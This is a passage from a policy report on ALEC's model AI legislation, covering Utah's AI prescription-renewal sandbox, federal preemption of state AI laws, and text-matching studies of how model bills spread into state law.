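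### AI prescription renewals

Utah's most contested agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The office signed it in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The system can renew 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies of nearly 200 common medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances or change a dose.

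In phase one of Utah's AI prescription pilot, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, physicians would review decisions afterward (KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026)). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it will not intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot depends partly on federal regulators not enforcing theirs.

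After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published early results in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office thought the safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the office had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

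These results are reassuring about physicians and the AI working together, but they are weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a physician had to authorize every renewal. A more useful measure is how often physicians disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. Under its current *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office expects companies to publish both rates.

The office has also changed the conditions for moving to phase two. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total, so a rarely used medicine could have advanced with hardly any cases. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines, which is still a small sample for detecting rare errors. If the AI made no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or up to about 120 serious mistakes a year at 10,000 renewals.

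The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. In a letter, the board called on the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot (Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026)). Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

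State officials refused the next day. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that they said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

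The office kept the pilot but changed how it works with doctors. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now discusses proposals with a working group from the board, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. If the office had consulted doctors earlier, it might have made some of these changes before the pilot began.

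Utah has approved more ambitious tests. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and Nolla Health's AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. At first, two physicians must approve each Nolla prescription. After hundreds of cases, the company can apply for lighter review if the AI and physicians agree at least 95 percent of the time and the AI never misses a condition that should stop it. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined the state's experiment by October.

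### Evidence from financial sandboxes

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from the United Kingdom, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one for financial technology in 2016. In its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), the FCA reported that it received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. About 90 percent of the companies that finished testing in the first round continued toward a wider launch. The sandbox may not explain this rate, because the FCA had picked promising companies and had no comparison group.

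*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) makes a better comparison. It tracks how much money companies raised before and after entering the sandbox, relative to companies that had not entered. Entry increased the amount raised by 15 percent and the probability of raising any by 50 percent, so if 20 of 100 similar companies would have found investors without entering, 30 would after entering. The paper attributes the gains partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors knowing more about the companies.

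Selection could still explain some of the difference, since the FCA may have chosen companies for strengths the data did not capture. More importantly, the study measured benefits to companies, not to their customers. Its results suggest AI sandboxes could help start-ups raise money, but they cannot show whether patients will be safe. A payment company can usually refund a customer after an error, but a patient may never recover from the wrong drug. Developers may also update an AI model during a test, so good results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

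The quality of supervision also matters. The FCA was an established financial regulator, whereas a new state AI office may have little staff or expertise. Lawfare's *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* supports sandboxes for some technology policies but calls for rigorous oversight, transparency and data sharing.

### Favored companies and exposed users

The British funding results also support a common objection to sandboxes, that they help the companies inside at the expense of rivals outside. The findings in ALEC's act describe specialized agencies as prone to "regulatory capture by special interests", but the act lets the office invite companies, choose among applicants and negotiate separate terms with each.

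Supporters can answer that anyone may apply and that exemptions are temporary. Utah also publishes its agreements, so a competitor can see what to ask for. A state could go further and offer the same relief to every company that meets published conditions. If a test succeeds, the legislature can change the rule for everyone. A company's advantage over competitors is harder to justify if it alone keeps an exemption for three years.

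The more serious objection is the risk to users. Utah requires participants in its clinical pilots to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and its agreements preserve patients' right to sue. ALEC's act requires neither insurance nor outside medical review. A state that adopted the act could grant exemptions, but its AI office would have to develop most of Utah's safeguards itself. Utah's own standards are somewhat flexible, since its office may accept a company's concrete commitment to add a safeguard later.

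The existing system also has risks. A patient who cannot get a timely renewal may run out of blood pressure medicine, and an AI that works at night could prevent that. Utah should compare the AI's errors with the harm from missed doses under the ordinary rules, which will require the data on benefits that it has postponed.

An office that promotes AI may also struggle to judge its own experiments impartially. Utah reduces this problem by requiring the relevant regulator to sign each agreement, and ALEC's act likewise makes the relevant agencies parties to agreements. ALEC's choice of the attorney general could help, because attorneys general enforce consumer protection law. But the same official would then both grant exemptions and prosecute companies that abuse them.

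Legislators would have little control over individual exemptions under either law, since the office only has to report to them once a year. ALEC takes a stricter view of executive power in its model act on legislative approval of agency rules, adopted in July 2026. It argues that rules made without such approval risk weakening democratic accountability. The same risk arises when an office suspends a requirement that the legislature enacted. A sponsor could address this concern by giving a legislative committee 30 days to object before any waiver of a statute takes effect.

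## State laws, federal preemption and ALEC's federalism

ALEC wrote its model policies for legislatures that are free to make their own AI laws. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried to take away much of that freedom, and the laws they object to most are ones ALEC also dislikes. This is awkward for ALEC because federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, is one of its stated principles. Congress could override laws like Colorado's in every state at once, but that would take the decision away from the state legislators who make up ALEC's membership.

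### How federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Preemption can also be implied, if federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules or if the two conflict. The clearest conflict is one in which nobody can comply with both laws, as Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI Federal Preemption or Federal Pressure* explains. For example, if Congress required developers to keep their safety frameworks secret, that law would preempt New York's requirement to publish them.

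Congress also decides how much state law to override. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, while a ceiling stops them from going further. A moratorium on state AI laws is a ceiling that Congress can impose without setting any federal rules.

The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not directly prohibit state legislatures from passing a law. A preemption statute has to regulate private parties, for instance by giving airlines a right to set fares without state interference. Congress could probably give AI developers a similar right.

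A president cannot preempt state laws alone, because an executive order instructs federal officials and is not a statute. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators that an order cannot directly preempt a state law but a federal regulation can. The agency that writes the regulation needs authority from Congress.

The administration can also ask courts to strike down state laws under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from obstructing interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) considers this argument weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court indicated that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors local businesses.

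Supporters of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even a neutral law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona lost that case because its only reason for requiring its cantaloupes to be packed in the state was to protect and promote its own growers. A law against catastrophic risks has a much weightier purpose, and a judge could strike it down only by overruling the legislature's estimate of its benefits. A law that exempted in-state developers would be far more vulnerable.

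### The moratorium and the executive order

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The ban exempted generally applicable laws and laws that promote AI (MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*). In the Senate, the ban became a condition for receiving certain federal funds.

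Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block her state's law protecting artists' voices from AI imitation. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas announced a compromise, but it exempted such laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025) objected that states might still be unable to enforce these laws.

The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once the moratorium was certain to fail. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that the provision would have nearly eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing".

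MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* reported that July that President Trump was still asking for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". Congress also left preemption out of the annual defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (full text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The third column of the table draws mainly on the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which reviewed the agencies' progress in June.

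| Instruction in the order | Deadline | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | 30 days | The Justice Department had joined the suit against Colorado |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | No list |
| The Commerce Department bars states on the list from some broadband money | 90 days | No notice |
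| The Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deception preempts state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | 90 days | No statement |

The order has had some effect without preempting any state law. Colorado replaced its AI law before a court had issued a final ruling on it, partly because of pressure from a lawsuit that the federal government supported.

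Bullock thinks the threat to funding could influence states more than the task force. The broadband program is worth $42.45 billion, and states may have more than $21 billion left after building networks. Wealthy states such as California and New York could give up their share and keep their laws. Smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the money more, so the threat would work best on legislatures already less likely to pass the laws the White House opposes.

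Under the order, the administration's proposal to Congress will not preempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, though that would be politically risky.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, is the proposal the order called for. It recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their power over zoning and their own use of AI. They could also enforce general laws against AI companies and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

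States would not be allowed to regulate AI development, punish developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it.

That last limit could cause disputes. Colorado's new law, for instance, makes employers explain a rejection only if an automated tool influenced it. A company could call this a burden on AI, and Colorado could reply that it protects consumers. The framework has no test for deciding between these two claims.

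In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft that would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as targeting state laws related to AI development, which would presumably include the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. If preemption began in 2027, Illinois could lose the first two years of the audits it requires from 2028.

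The Senate draft reported in September would have the federal government itself regulate much more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes talks led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would override state AI laws but also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published the bill's text.

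As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and state AI laws remained in force unless a court or legislature had stopped them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI, one from Trahan. All three would set a federal floor without overriding stronger state laws, almost the reverse of the 2025 moratorium.

### What ALEC has said

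ALEC seems never to have publicly supported or opposed the moratorium, the executive order or the federal drafts of 2026. In the toolkit, Morabito reports that Congress debated "to what extent" federal law should preempt the states, that one proposal failed, and that Trump then signed the order. The language is sympathetic to the administration. Morabito calls the state laws that the task force is to challenge "problematic" and the discrimination that Colorado's law addresses "supposed", but does not say whether Congress should preempt state laws.

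Morabito also writes that the order seeks to "forbid" conflicting state laws. The order uses that word to describe the future national framework, which Congress would have to enact. A reader of the toolkit could easily think, mistakenly, that the president had claimed the power to forbid those laws himself.

News coverage has made ALEC's view sound firmer than it is. Broadband Breakfast reported that ALEC had suggested inconsistent state mandates could complicate interstate commerce. The toolkit mentions a "growing 50-state patchwork", but its passage on commerce only describes the grounds on which the task force may sue.

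In interviews, Morabito has mostly discussed what states should do with their power. In a 2025 podcast quoted in ALEC's *Navigating AI Policy*, Morabito said ALEC's goal was to "empower states and make decisions closer to local communities". Morabito also said that gridlock in Congress had moved technology policy to the states. After the toolkit came out, Morabito described "a classic federalism debate" and said states were probably more successful when they focused on specific consumer harms (ALEC's *A Smarter Approach to AI and How States Can Lead The Way*). Both supporters and opponents of congressional intervention could give legislators this advice.

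None of the titles on ALEC's page of recent technology policies is about federal preemption of AI law, though ALEC could have taken a position if its members had wanted one. Its 2023 resolution calls for Congress, not the agencies, to make federal AI rules, and its tax act asks Congress to forbid discriminatory federal taxes. The resolution is in tension with the order's instructions to two federal agencies, although ALEC has not said so publicly.

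ALEC sometimes treats technology as a national matter. One of its resolutions opens by calling broadband "inherently an interstate service". The White House makes almost the same claim about AI development, but ALEC has not applied it to AI.

### Who should write the rules

Many of ALEC's usual allies want one national rule. In January 2026, more than 40 organizations, including NetChoice, the Abundance Institute and several state-level think tanks, signed Americans for Prosperity's letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*. ALEC did not sign, but that does not show that it disagrees.

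The signers want temporary preemption while Congress writes a lasting framework. They argue that a patchwork of laws raises prices and hurts small companies, and that without federal action a few states could set "de facto national standards" for everyone. They also say existing laws would still apply, so AI would not go unregulated. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* argues that American internet policy succeeded in part because it was mostly national.

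The case for one national rule is strongest for model development, because a company usually trains a model once and sells it in every state. A developer that changed its training for California would also change the product for Texans, who have no vote in California. The case is weaker for hiring tools or school software, which a vendor can set up differently for each customer. The letter contains no estimate of what the patchwork costs, and the three frontier laws already overlap a good deal.

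A second view is that states are laboratories that should keep their rules light. ALEC's president, Jonathan Williams, calls them "the nation's greatest laboratories of democracy". ALEC's *How States Can Help President Trump Usher in a Golden Age*, from early 2025, presents Utah's AI office as the model for other states. If an experiment like Utah's goes wrong, the damage is limited and other states can learn from it. But the same reasoning supports allowing experiments ALEC dislikes, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, which Morabito named as leaders in "what not to do". If states may try only light rules, their experiments cannot show whether stricter rules work better.

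Those who see states as the main protectors point out that Congress has not enacted general protections. In November 2025, attorneys general from 36 states and other jurisdictions argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the officers of the National Council of Insurance Legislators were "greatly disturbed" by the executive order and did not want to lose state solutions during "polarization and gridlock" in Washington.

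EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It is right about a president acting alone, but its claim is too broad about agencies, which can preempt state law when Congress has given them the authority. It is doubtful, though, that Congress has given any agency that authority over AI in general.

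Republicans are on both sides of this dispute. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he did not believe the administration could restrict state AI regulation and was promoting his own AI protections, according to LexisNexis (2025). Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wanted an alternative that would also protect children (Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025)). Texas representative Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored his state's broad AI law, joined legislators from Virginia and Utah in fighting the moratorium (Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025)).

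Ohio State Senator Louis Blessing blamed the technology industry for the moratorium, telling MLex that companies "simply do not want to be regulated". A year later, Blessing and a Massachusetts Democrat led a letter opposing the June draft, and more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed it (MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*).

Some of these Republicans want light regulation as much as ALEC does but disagree with other conservatives about whether Washington or the states should decide. South Carolina Representative Brandon Guffey agreed "on not overregulating" but denied that Washington could "take away my right to protect my constituents" (The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026)).

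### The seven policies under a federal override

The June draft would probably not preempt any of the seven ALEC policies, because none of them regulates how companies develop AI. The policies are more likely to conflict with the White House framework, which also covers the use of AI and developers' liability. The table applies the framework's recommendations as if Congress had enacted them.

| Model policy | Would it survive? | Would it still be needed? |
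|---|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | Yes | Less for AI rules, but still for local limits on data centers |
| Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Yes | Less, if a special AI tax counts as an undue burden |
| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | Yes | Main clause as before, but hardly the developer safe harbor |
| Stop Deepfake CSAM Act | Yes | Yes, where state law has a gap |
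| Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act | Probably | Yes, for victims who want to sue |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes | Yes, to ease older state rules |
| Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions | Yes, as it has no legal force | Only as a statement of opinion |

The Right to Compute Act would lose part of its purpose, because federal law would block many AI restrictions more securely than a state statute can. But the framework leaves zoning to the states, so a state could still use the act as it most likely would, to limit county moratoriums on data centers.

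A federal rule could protect developers from liability more than ALEC's safe harbor does, since the safe harbor leaves them liable for knowingly helping a customer discriminate. The framework would stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, and it mentions no exception for knowing help. Congress would probably need to add one, because a developer that deliberately helps a landlord exclude a religious group has also done wrong.

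ALEC's act on deepfake child sexual abuse material would more clearly survive preemption than its intimate deepfake act. The framework specifically protects state bans on child sexual abuse material, including material made with AI. It doesn't specifically protect bans on intimate images of adults, though it praises the TAKE IT DOWN Act and keeps laws that protect consumers. The 2025 moratorium raised a similar problem. Tabin (2025), testifying for the National Conference of State Legislatures, concluded that state crimes covering AI-made child abuse material would remain enforceable under it. ALEC's intimate deepfake act creates a civil claim instead of a crime, so it might have needed a different exception.

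The state AI office would have fewer AI-specific rules to review, but most of the obstacles it is meant to remove are older general laws, such as the licensing rules Utah eased for therapy and prescriptions. The framework would leave those laws in place. The office could not waive any new federal requirements.

This matters most for the September Senate draft, under which the single national rule might also be strict. If Congress let federal officials block unsafe models, a developer in Montana could not rely on the state's right to compute to release one anyway.

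## How far model bills shape state law

A model policy has no legal effect until a legislature passes it, so ALEC's influence depends on how often legislators use its texts. Researchers can fairly accurately count the bills that repeat ALEC's wording, but it is much harder to tell whether a state would have passed a similar law without ALEC.

### Tracing a model into a statute

The usual way to trace the influence of model bills is to compare their text with state bills using software. One common measure, cosine similarity, counts how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores word order. Suppose two bills contain only the words "right" and "compute", which appear 3 and 4 times in the first bill and 4 and 3 times in the second. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each pair of counts has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the score is 24 ÷ (5 ×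 5) = 0.96. Identical word counts would score 1.

Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, applied this measure to "Stand Your Ground" laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defense. Oklahoma's 2011 law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model and repeated entire passages word for word. A moderate score is much weaker evidence of copying, because two bills on the same subject share vocabulary even if nobody copied.

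Other programs look for strings of words in the same order. USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used one in a 2019 investigation that compared nearly 1 million bills with more than 2,100 models from many groups. Their program reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" matched "walking", and searched for shared strings of at least six words. It then scored each pair out of 100, and the reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They estimated that another 10,000 bills that scored below 80 probably came from models too. The program would miss a bill that borrowed a model's idea but reworded it.

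A sponsor's membership in ALEC is another clue, though a weak one. If nearly all of ALEC's 2,000 or so legislators are Republicans, they make up about half of all Republican state legislators. ALEC members will therefore sponsor many conservative bills that have nothing to do with ALEC.

### Eleven words from Montana

Right-to-compute bills are a good small test of text matching. The Montana Legislature limited restrictions on computing to those "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The phrases "narrowly tailored" and "compelling government interest" are poor evidence of copying, because judges have used them for decades. "Demonstrably necessary" is rarer, and courts usually write that a rule "serves" or "furthers" an interest rather than "fulfills" one. A bill with all eleven words in this order almost certainly shares a source with Montana's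 law.

ALEC's Right to Compute Act contains the same words, which ALEC took from Montana's law. A program would link any bill that contains them to ALEC, although the bill would match Montana's law just as well. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* credits the Montana law to Tanner Avery and the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank. A legislator elsewhere could have taken the words from the law, ALEC's model or a colleague's bill.

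Public statements can link a state bill to ALEC when the bill's text cannot. ALEC Action, ALEC's sister organization, backed New Hampshire's bill in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* and described it as building on ALEC's framework. This shows that ALEC's network promoted the bill, but not who drafted it.

Searching for an exact phrase can also miss a closely related bill. Ohio's right-to-compute bill leaves out "demonstrably necessary", but it repeats what looks like Montana's mistake in the number of an international standard. Shared mistakes are some of the best evidence of copying, since two drafters rarely make the same one independently. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) reports that a Missouri governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

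ALEC can spread a policy widely without having invented it. Florida passed its Stand Your Ground law in 2005, and ALEC based a model bill on it months later. Jansa and Garrett drew a network linking each state's law to the most similar earlier text. ALEC's model bill was the most central text in the network, and states had mostly borrowed from ALEC rather than from one another. Florida's law was not entirely independent of ALEC either, since the Center for Public Integrity reported that two ALEC members had sponsored it.

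### Counts of copied bills

Before the newspapers' 2019 investigation, *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, compared state bills with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group. Its count is broader than the newspapers' because it includes bills that share a model's concepts as well as its wording. One of the newspaper reporters described the 2019 investigation as the first concrete measure of how much legislation special interests write. Farrell (2019), in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, replied that this "wasn't exactly accurate", citing Hertel-Fernandez's earlier work.

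| Count | Years | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| ALEC's own count | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| 2019 investigation, ALEC models | 2010–2018 | nearly 2,900 | more than 600 | 21% |
| 2019 investigation, Council of State Governments models | 2010–2018 | more than 4,300 | 950 | 22% |

The most copied author in the investigation, the Council of State Governments, is a nonpartisan research body for state governments, not a business group. Across all groups, the reporters found at least 10,000 copied bills, about 1 percent of those they examined, and more than 2,100 became law. Bills copied from ALEC made up about 0.3 percent of all bills examined. That share is small, but it could still matter a great deal on a subject where ALEC has a model bill and few other groups do.

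A success rate of 14 to 21 percent is average or slightly better, since fewer than 15 percent of state bills pass on average. In 1995, ALEC's director, Samuel Brunelli, nonetheless told members that a rate above 20 percent made ALEC "a good investment" (The American Prospect, 2023). The rate is weak evidence of ALEC's own effect, because sponsors tend to introduce its bills in legislatures that already favor them. *Text as Policy*, a study of 500,000 state bills, found that legislators with similar ideologies use similar text in general.

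### Who copies, and how well copied laws work

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) offers the most detailed explanation of why legislators use ALEC's model bills. Writing a bill takes ideas, research, legal drafting and witnesses. ALEC supplies all of these, and its help should matter most to legislators who already agree with business but have little time or staff. To test this, Hertel-Fernandez combined an internal ALEC list of 231 state laws from 1995 with a survey of legislators from the same year.

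The results fit the theory. Half the states had enacted three or fewer ALEC bills, while Virginia had enacted 21. The statistical model predicts 14 ALEC laws where legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and helping constituents, and about two where they spent the most. It predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. Legislative resources mattered much more in conservative states than in liberal ones.

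ALEC compiled the list itself and had a reason to count generously. One year of data from 49 states also cannot prove that scarce resources caused the copying. But Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They scored each new law from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest earlier one. Their model predicts a score about 21 points higher in New Hampshire, whose legislature is the least professional by their measure, than in California, whose legislature is the most professional. Lack of money for staff seemed the most likely reason, although one of their statistical checks did not confirm it.

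Researchers disagree about whether junior or experienced legislators are more likely to sponsor ALEC bills. Hertel-Fernandez found that junior legislators were, while Mary Kroeger, whose work Jansa and Garrett summarize, found that experienced and better-resourced legislators were. Both found that conservatives used the bills more.

Copying may also produce worse laws. Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell studied state laws on bullying, teenage vaping and organ donation, and measured results such as how many people registered as donors. Copied laws were about 12 percent less successful than customized ones, according to Route Fifty (2022). Jansa still thinks a copied law is better than none. He suspects that copying skips the negotiations in which people notice practical problems. A state that copied ALEC's intimate deepfake act, for example, would have a law that doesn't cover fake nudes.

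### Copied language in AI bills

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues compared three model bills with 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They split each text into sentences and measured how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into another. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80 percent or better in the bill.

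| Model | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A bill reportedly from Workday, the recruiting software company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The three models together account for 25 matches, or 1.4 percent of the bills. ALEC's four matches came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah.

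Even four is probably too high a count of legislators who copied ALEC. ALEC's board finalized the model in August 2024, after most legislatures had finished for the year, so the two bills from 2024 may well be older than the model. The Utah match is very likely SB 149, the law that supplied much of the model's wording. Similarity scores don't show which text came first, so a program that relies on them counts ALEC's source as a copy.

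The method undercounts in other ways. The data end before ALEC adopted its three 2025 AI policies, and Pham and colleagues did not test the deepfake acts. The central rule of the Right to Compute Act is a single sentence, so a bill that copied only that rule could never reach the threshold of ten matches. The threshold also affects longer bills. Connecticut's SB 2, which journalists at The Record had linked to the Workday model, fell below it, while an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had missed was above it.

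### Arizona in 2026

Between 2010 and 2018, Arizona legislators introduced at least 209 bills copied from ALEC models, and 57 became law. Only Mississippi considered and passed more. A week after the toolkit came out, the newsletter AZ AI Agenda reported that Arizona lawmakers were "already echoing its core ideas". The newsletter linked six bills to the toolkit and noted that State Senator T.J. Shope sits on ALEC's board.

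The closest link is HB 2592, from Representative Justin Wilmeth, who leads the House committee on AI. Under the bill, state agencies had to look for uses of AI and remove rules that unnecessarily restrict it. They could adopt a new rule specifically on AI or computing only if the legislature had authorized them to address a particular harm. The rule also had to be the least restrictive one available, its benefits had to clearly outweigh its effects on innovation, and it could not favor established companies.

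The Arizona House of Representatives' bill *artificial intelligence; state agencies; rules* (2026) defines a "computational resource" much as ALEC's Right to Compute Act does. It also mentions "regulatory capture", as ALEC's model for an AI office does, but that is a standard term in economics. The eleven words from Montana do not appear in the bill. It directs agencies to use existing staff for AI, whereas ALEC's model would create a new office.

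The toolkit itself could not have been the source of HB 2592, because a House committee approved the bill on February 5, three weeks before ALEC put the toolkit online. Wilmeth could still have used Montana's law or the Right to Compute Act, which ALEC had adopted the previous July.

The table sorts the six bills by how closely they match ALEC's texts or aims. For bills without a confirmed final result, the last column gives the latest stage reported in the newsletter in early March or in Legilist's tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, in April.

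| Bill | What it would do | Link to the toolkit | Outcome or latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 2592 | Promote AI in agencies and limit their AI rules | Some shared text | Vetoed June 19 |
| HB 2133 | Ban pornographic deepfakes | Shared aim | Advancing in March |
| HB 2311 | Make AI companies tell children that they are talking to a bot | Resemblance | Enrolled in April |
| HB 2371 | Allow AI-assisted arbitration in divorces | Resemblance | Enrolled in April |
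| HB 2410 | Protect the privacy of people who ask AI for legal advice | Resemblance | Advancing in March |
| HB 4080 | Set up AI pilots in nursing | Resemblance | Advancing in March |

HB 2133 has the same goal as ALEC's deepfake acts, but by then so did laws in most other states. The four bills in the "resemblance" rows match only the toolkit's general preference for narrow rules or for more use of AI. HB 2311 even puts a new duty on AI companies that none of ALEC's seven policies includes. The newsletter described some of these cases as "alignment" and did not claim that anyone had copied ALEC's policies.

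An enrolled bill has normally passed both chambers, but the governor can still veto it. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, had vetoed 151 bills by June 23, according to *The Veto Queen is back* (Buchanan, 2026). *How divided government shaped Arizona's 2026 session* (Gerard, 2026) describes a session with a record number of bills and a lower success rate.

HB 2592 passed the Senate 16 to 11 and the House, on its final vote, 32 to 23, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592*. Both totals were well below the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Hobbs called the bill redundant and thought it would make responsible adoption of AI harder. Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship throughout the years when Arizona passed its 57 ALEC laws, but such bills now need a Democratic governor's signature.

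The legislature did not adopt everything the AI industry might want either. The budget Hobbs signed in June stopped new tax incentives for data centers for three years (Blasdell, 2026, *Hobbs signs $18.3B bipartisan budget*).

### Corporate authors and ALEC's reply

Companies vote on ALEC's drafts alongside legislators, and critics object that companies are helping to write laws out of public view. At ALEC's 2017 meeting in Denver, staff kept an Arizona Republic reporter out of the task force sessions, and ALEC discouraged members from photographing drafts. According to Hertel-Fernandez, a senior ALEC official has acknowledged that outsiders, including companies and lawyers, write most of the model bills. One of the AI policies, the tax act, came from an outside advocacy group, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

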